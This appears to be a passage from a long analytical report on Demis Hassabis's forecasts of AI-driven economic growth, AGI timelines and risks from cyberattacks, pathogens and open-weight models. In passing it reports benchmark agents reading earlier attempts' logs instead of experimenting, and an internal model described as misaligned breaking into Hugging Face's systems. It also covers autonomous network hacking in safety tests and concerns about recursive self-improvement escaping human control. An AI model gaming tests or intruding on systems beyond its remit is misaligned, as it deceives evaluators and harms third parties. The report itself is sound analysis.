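Aghion and his co-authors also explained why this might not happen. When one part of the economy becomes much more productive, its prices fall and it shrinks as a share of spending, so growth comes to depend on the parts that are essential but hard to improve. Farming, the classic case, employed about 40% of American workers around 1900 and now employs fewer than 2%, so even a huge improvement in tractors would do little for total output.

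This limit can be severe. Suppose every product needs a fixed mix of tasks, AI takes over a share a of the work at no cost, and people move to the remaining tasks. Output can then rise to at most 1/(1 − a) times its old level. Doubling output requires AI to do half of all work, an elevenfold rise requires 91%, and a thousandfold rise requires 99.9%. In practice, people can often replace an expensive task with a cheap one, which loosens the limit. But the two larger versions of Hassabis's claim still require AI to do almost all work, including physical work, within the decade.

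Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, reached a far smaller number in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of work in the US economy and that companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. He multiplied that share by an average cost saving of about 14% to get a productivity gain of roughly 0.7% in total over the decade. The calculation is clear, but it depends on experiments with early chatbots and leaves out any speeding up of research. It is a reasonable estimate of what the tools of 2023 would have done had they barely improved, but weak evidence about AGI.

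Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections to explosive growth and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They still concluded that high confidence was unwarranted, partly because they could not tell how strictly governments would regulate AI or how much physical bottlenecks would matter. Those doubts are more serious for Hassabis's forecast than for one covering the whole century, because his covers only a decade and power stations, factories and mines take years to build.

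### What the 2026 figures show

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The first estimate was 3.4%. In *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, Brown (2026) attributes the upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment driven by AI and software. But one strong quarter does not establish a trend, and Brown's chart shows growth of just 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025.

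Much of this growth is also spending on AI rather than a benefit from it. A data centre adds to GDP while people are building it, even if nobody ever uses it. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reported that, in the first estimate, business investment rose at a 12.7% annual rate and investment in information processing equipment at 37.4%. Some of that money went abroad. When an American company buys a foreign chip, the purchase counts as investment, but statisticians subtract it as an import. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) noted that surging chip imports had reduced growth and that data centres had displaced home building.

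Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, is a better test of whether AI helps people produce more. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), published on November 5 before GDP was revised upward, reported the official figure that productivity in businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% that quarter. Manufacturing productivity grew at a rate of only 0.3%. Over the year to the third quarter, productivity rose by 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

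That is a respectable rate but not an acceleration. CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs* gives 3.0% for 2024 and a preliminary 2.2% for 2025. Productivity is growing faster than in the decade before the pandemic, when it grew by about 1.5% a year, but AI probably did not start the improvement. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* dates it from the beginning of 2023, only weeks after ChatGPT came out, when hardly any company had reorganised its work around AI. At 2.1% a year, productivity would take 33 years to double. Even the mildest version of Hassabis's claim requires output per hour to grow more than three times as fast, unless people work much longer hours.

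The effects on jobs are easier to see among young people. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, worked with the payroll company ADP to build a dashboard that follows 4.6 million workers. In *‘We are driving in the fog’*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was shrinking by more than 4% a year, while the labour market as a whole looked calm. In August, the lab reported that a larger dataset showed no widespread displacement, but that the AI employment gap for young workers had widened to 19%.

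These results depend on which jobs count as exposed. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of exposure, some based on what workers use chatbots for and others on what AI could do in theory. According to Lichtenberg, who quotes him, Slok found that the measures disagree most about jobs widely considered at risk, such as telemarketers and tax preparers. Weak hiring can also hit young people first for reasons unrelated to AI. The gap is an early warning, but the disruption so far is much smaller than the comparison with the Industrial Revolution suggests.

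### Should the effects be visible yet?

Past general-purpose technologies were slow to affect the economy. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but Crafts calculated in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004) that steam added very little to British productivity growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect after 1850. Early engines burned a lot of coal, and water wheels were often cheaper.

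Electricity was faster but still took decades. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. Paul David found in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors still provided less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery in 1900 and reached half only around 1920. At first, owners put one large motor in place of the steam engine and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and designed new buildings in which machines could stand wherever the work required.

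People have taken up AI much faster than either. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that nearly 40% of working-age Americans had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. Companies have been slower, with about one in ten US firms telling the Census Bureau in autumn 2025 that they had recently used AI to produce goods or services. The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds* likewise describes adoption as limited but rising, especially in large firms. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails but otherwise works as before is much like the factory owner who replaced the engine and kept the belts.

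This history partly supports Hassabis. If AI is spreading ten times faster than steam did, four years after ChatGPT corresponds to forty years after Watt's patent, or about 1809, when steam had made almost no difference to British productivity. We should therefore expect ordinary productivity figures in 2026 whether Hassabis is right or AI is a fairly normal technology. The expected figures should differ in the early 2030s, when the tenfold timetable reaches the years in which steam transformed Britain.

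### The economists' answer

Hassabis was less patient with economists who look for AI's effects in GDP. In McDowell's transcript, he replies that AI will be ten times the Industrial Revolution, so they should start planning. But the economists doubt that the effect will be that large, and pointing to steam would have answered them better than repeating his claim.

He was right that they should plan for the possibility, and by July many of them agreed. On July 13, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a short statement, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced. It makes three points:

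- AI may become radically more powerful within ten years.
- This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, over a vastly shorter time, with risks such as large-scale job losses and opportunities such as much higher living standards.
- Economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand the change and to build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

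The statement comes close to Hassabis's claim, but it doesn't mention a factor of ten, and its first two points describe only what "may" or "could" happen. Tom Cunningham, one of the organisers and a researcher at METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, said that "we are driving in the fog". So the signatories agree that the possibility is serious but do not predict that it will happen.

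Some of the signatories have a stake in AI. The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed, and another organiser, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, was on leave at Anthropic. Acemoglu's signature is therefore more telling. He had called much of the talk about AI and productivity "brainless", as Lichtenberg recounts, but recent advances had made him more worried about near-term disruption. His comment on the statement was about redirecting AI to help workers and reduce risks, not about explosive growth. Economists also remain divided about jobs. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal survey from the month before, in which eight of 16 leading economists expected no net change in employment, five expected losses and three expected gains.

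### Do people and organisations set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but not at the speed of the technology. They argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the transformation more than progress in the models will. Two of them made a similar case in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

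They sort opinions by whether someone takes AI's potential seriously and whether that person also takes seriously the bottlenecks between a capable model and its effects, and they think too few people do both. In their view, many heads of AI companies take the potential seriously but not the bottlenecks, for example when predicting a century of progress in a few years. Other people treat existing professions and rules as fixed and try to protect them from AI.

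Medicine is their main example, and it is directly relevant to Hassabis's hopes for Isomorphic Labs. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, with two for discovery and eight for clinical trials and approval. If AI made discovery instantaneous, the drug would still take eight years. If regulators and companies also found a safe way to halve the remaining time, it would take four. Kapoor and colleagues think too many people identify the bottleneck without asking how to widen it, for instance by testing drugs partly in computer simulations.

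Hassabis does not fit neatly into their chart. He predicts a compressed century, but he also told Stanford's students that economists, social scientists and philosophers have to help decide what happens next. He has not explained how hospitals, courts and ministries could change ten times faster than in the past.

The authors also doubt that AI will soon automate research, which the explosive growth models depend on. AI has improved rapidly on tasks whose results a computer can check, and they see a widening gap between these and open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. This is useful evidence about those agents, but it could go out of date quickly, and they plan to repeat the tests with better models.

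Their argument about organisations holds up better, but it also has a weakness. An old company does not have to change if a new one replaces it. Entrepreneurs could build firms around AI from the start, as manufacturers built new factories around electric motors, and customers could switch to them within a few years. That is plausible for software, advertising or accounting, but much less so for hospitals, electricity grids and governments, which are harder to replace. Growth could therefore be very fast in some industries and ordinary in others, and the slow ones would make up more and more of the economy.

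### A new Keynes and a new economic system

Levin said at Stanford that economists rarely imagine a very different future. He named John Maynard Keynes as an exception and said the world might need another. Hassabis replied that perhaps the new Keynes was in the audience, and later said that economics needs giants like Keynes who can work out what should happen after scarcity.

Levin was thinking of *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), in which Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher by 2030 and that people would work about fifteen hours a week. He was roughly right about incomes in Britain and the United States, but full-time employees still work more than twice as long as he expected. The elevenfold version of Hassabis's claim would mean more growth in one decade than Keynes predicted for a century.

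Keynes's mistake about working hours matters for the idea of post-scarcity. He distinguished needs that people feel whatever others have, such as food, from the desire to be better off than their neighbours, which he thought might be insatiable. He expected the first kind to become less urgent and people to turn to other things. Instead, most people spent much of their extra income on more and better goods, including many that did not exist in 1930.

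Hassabis expects AI to end scarcity. In February 2026 he predicted "radical abundance" and a new golden era of discovery within 10 to 15 years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead*). At Stanford he spoke of using the resources of the whole solar system in the next 10, 20 or 30 years. He argued for a new economic system on the grounds that all the existing ones arose in a zero-sum world of limited resources.

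The premise that modern economies are zero-sum is mistaken. When two people trade freely, both usually expect to gain, and the Industrial Revolution eventually made nearly everyone in Britain richer without making others poorer by the same amount. He may have meant competition for a fixed stock of land or oil, which can be zero-sum.

AI also would not end scarcity in the economic sense, where people want more of something than there is. Even if food, medicine and energy became almost free, only a few people could live on a particular beach or own a Vermeer. Computing power would be scarce too, since any amount of it would have competing uses. Markets are quite good at allocating scarce goods, and abundant goods, like air, don't need to be allocated, so a much richer world could keep using markets to decide who uses what.

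His argument is much stronger about income. Most people today get their share of what the economy produces by being paid for their work. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled what happens to wages as machines take over more tasks. If some work always remains for people, wages can keep rising along with output. If machines can eventually do everything, wages may rise for a while and then collapse, even as the economy grows faster than ever. People who own no capital would then be poor even though the economy produced plenty, and Engels' pause would not end.

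That would require a different way of distributing income, a very large change but a smaller one than a new economic system. Governments could tax capital and pay everyone an income, or give each citizen a share in the companies that own the machines. No country has yet had to support most of its people without wages. Alaska has done something similar to these proposals on a small scale since 1982, paying residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. But the dividend is usually one or two thousand dollars, and nearly all Alaskans of working age still depend on wages.

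## How soon does he expect AGI, and how has the forecast held up?

Hassabis predicts a decade of upheaval beginning with AGI, so his date for AGI determines how long he thinks society has to prepare. In December 2025 he said AGI was five to ten years away, and by October 2026 he expected it in two to three years. He did change his mind, but some of the shift comes from loose phrasing by him and reporters.

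| Occasion | What he said | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| Axios summit, December 2025 | "like 5 to 10 years away" | 2030–2035 |
| Davos, January 2026 | "still on the same kind of timeline" as even odds by the end of the decade; later "five to 10 years away" | Even odds by 2030, or 2031–2036 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | "on the horizon in five to eight years" | 2031–2034 |
| Stanford, May 2026 | 2030 "plus or minus a year" | 2029–2031 |
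| Axios interview, May 2026 | Around 2030, possibly 2029 | 2029–2030 |
| Wall Street Journal, October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |

### What changed and what did not

The first forecast in the table comes from Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025). The last comes from Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), which quotes Hassabis telling the Journal "I'm updating nearer and nearer" but paraphrases his estimate. The two ranges do not overlap, since the earliest date he gave in December was late 2030 and the latest he gave in October was autumn 2029.

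Hassabis's forecasts in between are less consistent. The Davos transcript in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) shows that the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes, supplied the even odds of AGI by 2030 that news reports often credit him with giving there. She reminded him that he had given that forecast a year earlier and asked whether he stood by it. He roughly agreed, then later spoke of "my timelines of like five to 10 years away". Five years from January 2026 is 2031, so the two answers conflict. In another 2025 interview he had given even odds of AGI within five to ten years, a much longer forecast than even odds by 2030.

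Reporters added to the confusion by giving different figures. IANS's *AGI on the horizon, AI a huge opportunity for India's youth* (2026) quoted "five to eight years" from the New Delhi summit, while Business Today's account of the same event described AGI as "potentially arriving within five years". The Chinese outlet The Paper changed his Stanford forecast to "three to five years", give or take one. His remark to Axios about 2029 doesn't necessarily move the forecast earlier, because that year was already within the range he gave at Stanford.

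How far his forecast moved depends on the starting point. The middle of his range moved about four years earlier, from mid-2033 in December to spring 2029 in October. If his real view was even odds by 2030, he moved by little more than a year. The smaller shift is more plausible because he has kept returning to 2030 for a long time. DeepMind's founders predicted in 2010 that AGI would take about twenty years, and he said in April 2026 that they were roughly on track. He again said "around 2030", and put the odds at about 50%, in an interview summarised by The AI Corner, a business newsletter. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who was on stage with him, rejected both his date and his framing of the question.

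Hassabis's 50% estimate for AGI by 2030 means he must take seriously the chance that it arrives well after 2031. His range of "plus or minus a year" therefore sounds more certain than his odds allow, even though he criticised other AI leaders at Stanford for being "way too certain".

In May 2023, Hassabis said human-level AI might be "just a few years" away (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*). This forecast is difficult to check because "a few" is vague. If it means three years, the period has passed, and if it means five, it runs until 2028.

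### The Einstein test

Hassabis sets a high bar for AGI because he includes producing original scientific ideas in the full range of human cognition. At Davos he said that coming up with a question or theory is "much, much harder" than solving an existing conjecture. He proposes the Einstein test, in which developers train a system only on knowledge from before one of Einstein's discoveries and see whether it can make the discovery itself.

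There are two versions. Kanchwala describes one with a 1911 cutoff, where the goal is to produce general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. The Asia Business Daily quotes Hassabis giving those dates. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026) describes another with a 1901 cutoff, where the goal is to produce the work in Einstein's 1905 papers, which explained the photoelectric effect and Brownian motion and introduced special relativity and E = mc².

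The choice of version matters because the available clues differ. By 1901 physicists had several clues to special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. One was Michelson and Morley's failure to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium they thought carried light. General relativity had much less evidence behind it. Newton's theory of gravity worked almost perfectly, and the best-known exception was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit. But training data up to 1911 would include Einstein's first steps toward the theory. In 1907 he proposed that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and in 1911 he published a calculation of how gravity bends light.

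Either version would be hard to run fairly. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* describes a model with 3.3 billion parameters that researcher Michael Hla trained on about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) written before 1900. Developers train modern models on trillions of tokens, hundreds of times as much text. If a small model like Hla's failed, the cause might be a lack of originality or too little training text. If it succeeded, critics would search the training data for a modern preface or footnote that gave away the answer.

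One way around the shortage of old text is to test models on invented laws of nature. The British research agency ARIA (2026) has built a benchmark in which agents try to discover the hidden rules of simulated worlds. Each model gets three attempts in each world, and the best one counts. Leaks were still a problem in early runs, when some agents read the logs of previous attempts instead of doing their own experiments.

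The test also doesn't quite match his definition. Almost no one could derive relativity, so an AI could fail the test and still think as well as nearly everyone. It could also pass and still be bad at planning a house move or comforting a friend. The test is best seen as a demanding check of one ability, originality, which Hassabis thinks current systems lack.

### Has AGI already arrived?

Some of his rivals say AGI has already arrived. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said humanity had entered the AGI era. Three days later, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was asked how many years away AGI was and said, "I think it's now". 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, reports both remarks and adds that Huang saw no chance of thousands of AI agents building a company like Nvidia on their own.

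Different definitions of AGI explain much of the disagreement. OpenAI's, as TIME summarised it in 2025, is a technology that does most economically valuable tasks better than people can. A system could meet that standard by doing office work well, without ever proposing a new theory. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses a standard much closer to Hassabis's. He forecast a model that works at the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields by 2026 or 2027, and at Davos he said he did not expect to be far off. Brockman could therefore be right under OpenAI's definition even if Hassabis is right that AGI, as he defines it, has not arrived.

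### What he thinks is missing

In February, according to Asianet Newsable (2026), Hassabis named three gaps in current systems: continual learning, long-term planning and consistency. Continual learning means learning from experience after training ends. Today's models can keep notes, but their parameters usually stay fixed until the next round of training. Hassabis told Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, that the problem "has not been cracked yet". Models are also inconsistent, and may solve a very hard problem and then fail an easy one.

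He added original hypotheses to the list at Davos and said his idea of AGI includes robots that work in the physical world. In December he had guessed that AGI would need larger models plus one or two more breakthroughs as important as the transformer or AlphaGo. His October forecast leaves little time to make those breakthroughs and turn them into reliable products.

### The evidence since May

AI has improved faster than its recent trend since the Stanford talk. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, against 169 for GPT-6 Astra. At the earlier rate, the best score would have risen only two or three points in the roughly two months between those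 releases. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied the record, so the jump was not limited to one company.

This is good evidence of speed but weak evidence of which abilities are missing, because a model can raise its score by getting better at tasks that benchmarks already measure. According to 程, Hassabis sees gains on such fixed tests as improvements in narrow skills.

Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) is closer to his question about scientific creativity. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks and had it design experiments and draw conclusions. A fixed coding agent did the programming, which separated the choice of experiments from coding ability. They also recruited 24 experts and compared the model with the best human attempt on each task. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power, so it would have needed about 43 hours of computing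 where the best expert used 100. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which would be a sixteenfold gain over a year.

The result is relevant to long-term planning and, to some extent, to original ideas, because a good experiment often begins with a good guess. The model beat even the best attempts. But the researchers chose the tasks, and there were only eight, all about AI. Choosing an efficient experiment for a given question is also easier than finding a question that changes a field. When Kapoor and colleagues tested whether agents could produce whole research papers, expert reviewers rejected the results.

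The most impressive results are the mathematical ones from autumn 2026. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). On October 6 the company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the papers had proof code that a computer can check. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

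On December 4, OpenAI published a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that an internal model constructed "exotic" spheres, which are continuously but not smoothly equivalent to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere. Lean, a program that checks proofs, verified the main result.

These results go well beyond rearranging known arguments. Constructing an object that mathematicians had failed to find for decades takes an original idea in any ordinary sense. But people had already asked the questions, and at Davos Hassabis described asking them as the highest form of scientific creativity. He also expected mathematics and coding to be easier to automate than natural science, because a computer can check the output, whereas a chemist may have to make a compound to test a prediction.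 The autumn's results therefore support his view of mathematics, but they don't show that AI can do the same in a laboratory.

This evidence supports an earlier date, since progress on planning and problem-solving has been faster than the old trend. It gives much less support to an outer limit of 2029. None of it directly tests continual learning or robots, and it is weak evidence about whether one system is consistent across everyday tasks.

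### Soft and recursive self-improvement

Hassabis's forecast depends partly on how much AI speeds up AI research. Today's coding agents allow "soft self-improvement," in which people still decide what to try and whether it worked. Full recursive self-improvement would need no human involvement.

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks: four to write code, four to run experiments and two to choose ideas and interpret results. If agents make the coding almost instant, the project still takes six weeks. If a model also chooses experiments 2.3 times as efficiently, and computing power limits the experiments, they take less than two weeks and the whole project takes under four. For the process to become recursive, each project must produce a model that does the next one better.

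*TasteVal* shows why the distinction is becoming less clear. In May, Hassabis described agents that helped with coding. By October, a model could also choose experiments more efficiently than the best experts, at least on those eight tasks. Choosing experiments is one of the jobs that "soft" self-improvement leaves to people. The researchers still set the goals, and nobody used the findings to build a successor automatically, so the loop remained open.

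At Davos, Amodei thought he and Hassabis disagreed about dates mainly because they disagreed about how fast this loop would close for coding, though he acknowledged that AI cannot speed up some parts of it, such as making chips. Hassabis could see the loop working in coding and mathematics, but said that in messier fields "you may need AGI itself" to close it. Waiting for physical experiments and robots would slow it down further. In June, according to AI科技大本营's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！* (2026), he doubted that a model could reach AGI by improving itself on code and text alone, because intelligence requires understanding the physical world. This is one reason DeepMind builds video models.

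In a November conversation with the investor Reid Hoffman, summarised in TT的AI和科技新消息's *谷歌AI一号人物哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026), Hassabis also worried that recursive self-improvement without human review could outrun people's ability to control it and produce an intelligence they could not understand. He would therefore not want a lab to rush recursive self-improvement, even though it is the development most likely to make his October date come true.

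### How far to trust the forecast

Forecasts by the heads of AI companies have been fairly accurate lately. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. The public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on other questions) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more bullish than most, but he still forecast a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of the year. Models reached 94% by September.

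This is a good reason not to dismiss a date just because it comes from a lab, but a weaker reason to believe a date for AGI. Forecasts of revenue and benchmark scores can be settled within months, whereas people disagree about whether AGI is already here. Someone could also predict revenue and benchmark scores correctly and still misjudge how long continual learning will take.

Hassabis suspects that some AI leaders' messages serve to raise money, but the same suspicion applies to him because he also has money at stake. An early date for AGI helps justify Alphabet's spending and makes Isomorphic Labs more attractive to investors, who put in $2.1 billion in May, according to The Paper. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that Hassabis's change of job in August was part of a restructuring that followed model delays and prominent departures. He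 kept Isomorphic, so he still had a financial interest after the change.

His record is hard to explain as a simple sales pitch, though. TIME described his 2025 forecast of five to ten years as rather pessimistic by the industry's standards, while his rivals were raising money on much earlier dates. A later date could also suit a company that had fallen behind, so commercial interest could bias him in either direction. He also wants to push governments and economists to prepare, which gives him a reason to stress the early end of his range regardless of Alphabet's interests. His even odds for 2030 are easier to defend than the October figure, because he held to them for longer and they allow for the breakthroughs he thought were still missing.

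## Why would there be little margin for error?

A short timetable does not by itself leave "little margin for error", even if AGI arrives by 2030. People have made serious mistakes with many new technologies and then corrected them. One example is the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner. After one broke up in flight in January 1954, the airline BOAC grounded the others, but it let them fly again before anyone knew the cause. Another broke up in April. Investigators then found that repeated pressurisation had cracked the cabin's metal, and manufacturers built later jets differently.

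The two Comet crashes killed 56 people. The aviation industry could learn from them because the harm was limited to those two flights, engineers could find the fault, and airlines could ground every Comet. Hassabis's warning makes sense if AI lacks some of these advantages.

### The argument step by step

Hassabis has not published a full argument for the phrase, which only The Stanford Daily recorded. His other remarks provide parts of one, and readers have to infer the rest.

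| Step | Did Hassabis state it? |
|---|---|
| Some harms from AI cannot be undone | By implication, when he mentions designed pathogens and "something catastrophic" |
| Dangerous capabilities spread faster than defences | Half of it. He describes the spread but does not compare it with the speed of defence |
| Progress outruns understanding | Yes, at Stanford and in July |
| Trial and error, which served earlier technologies, may therefore fail | No |

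The first step matters most. If people could repair every harm, AI that spread quickly and that nobody fully understood would do damage, but society could still learn from its mistakes. The next two steps are reasons people might fail to prevent the harms they cannot repair.

### Cyberattacks

Hassabis called AI a "dual purpose technology" at Stanford. According to the newspaper, he said that models that could cure diseases or unlock fusion energy could also help someone design a pathogen or launch a cyberattack. Cybersecurity is the clearest case, because an engineer trying to repair a flaw in a program and a criminal trying to exploit it both have to find it first.

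Anthropic faced this problem in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at hacking. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but weaker evidence that it was much better at finding them. Hassabis told Axios in May that Mythos had caught businesses and governments unprepared and was "a good warning shot across the bow".

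Models have improved a lot since then. The British government's AI Security Institute tests them on simulated company networks, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) compares two of these tests. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest network, which had stronger security and no planted way in. They succeeded in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded.

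Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the newest model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. But the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is strong evidence of rapid progress, but much weaker evidence that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a real company. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

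People can repair the damage from most cyberattacks by restoring backups and replacing stolen passwords. An attack on a hospital or a power grid can kill people, but it usually stops spreading once engineers disconnect the affected machines. Cybersecurity shows how quickly a dangerous ability can appear, but it is not the best example of irreversible harm.

### Biological risk

A contagious pathogen is a better example because it spreads by itself and nobody can reverse the deaths it causes. Defence is also slow. Scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and regulators didn't authorise the first vaccines until that December, even though development was very fast by historical standards.

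The evidence that AI would help someone cause such a disaster is mixed. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Jasper Götting and colleagues, 2025) tested models and expert virologists on difficult questions about practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the experts, even on questions matched to each expert's field. But laboratory work involves more than answering questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core sequence, a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks.

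This trial is reassuring about beginners using the models of mid-2025, but less informative about trained biologists or the far more capable models of late 2026. Hassabis was fairly careful on this point, writing in his July essay that nuclear and biological threats "may soon emerge" while treating the cyber problem as already here.

### How quickly abilities spread

A company that runs a model on its own computers can add safeguards, block a user or withdraw the model. It gives up that control when it releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Users can then change the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

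In July, Hassabis told Axios that today's cyber capabilities, along with much graver biological and nuclear threats, could exist in open-source models within 18 months (by January 2028), beyond any government's control. He added that the leading labs' own future models would bring risks too.

For cybersecurity, 18 months now looks too long. In October 2026, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index was GLM-5.3, a Chinese model from Z.ai. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that it matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that solved the institute's hardest network, on September 3. If the gap stays the same, an open-weight model will match Astra around March or April 2027.

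Other measurements also give a gap of months. In July, the AI Security Institute put the cyber gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) looked at general ability in December and found that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind and the best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. These figures come from different tests, so the October estimate does not show that the cyber gap has widened since July.

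At Stanford, Hassabis presented the same short delay as good news, although it is just as short for criminals. In McDowell's transcript, he says everyone can use roughly what the frontier labs have "with a delay of just a few months".

Defenders have to prepare before criminals obtain the same ability. If that takes criminals seven months longer, a browser company that needs one month to find and repair flaws has six months to spare, but a hospital that needs two years to replace an old machine is exposed for 17 months. Seven months would also have been too short to develop even the coronavirus vaccines, and defenders would first have to know which pathogen to prepare for.

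Defenders also lose time between making a repair and delivering it. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's code before users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) showed in a controlled test that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox has more than 200 million users, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The test supports the second step of the argument, although a browser company could shorten this delay by delivering updates sooner.

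### The "bad actor problem"

The Stanford Daily reported that Hassabis asked supporters of open-source AI how they plan to deal with the "bad actor problem". They have several good answers, but none provides a way to recall a model after its release.

One is that open models help defenders. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data online. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion mainly to a highly capable research model that OpenAI used only internally. Hugging Face defended itself with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, according to a headline in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*.

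Open models also allow outside scrutiny. Lee could test GLM-5.3 without asking its developer to disable any safeguards, whereas the institute depends on companies to do this for closed models. Competition from open models keeps prices down and prevents a few companies from deciding who may use AI. Customers can also lose access to a closed model suddenly, as Anthropic's did when a US government order froze its best models in June.

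Supporters also ask how much harm open models *add*. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that critics should compare the risk with what people can already do using search engines, textbooks and closed models. This is the right comparison, but its result changes as models improve, and an open model that added almost no risk in 2024 could have a successor that adds a lot.

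Nathan Lambert, who writes about and supports open models, had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and little had changed more than a month after its release. He reconsidered after "Black October", a wave of critical software flaws and reported hacks in autumn 2026. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and that "fine" understated the expensive period of repair to come. He also pointed out that finding a flaw is only one of several steps in a successful attack.

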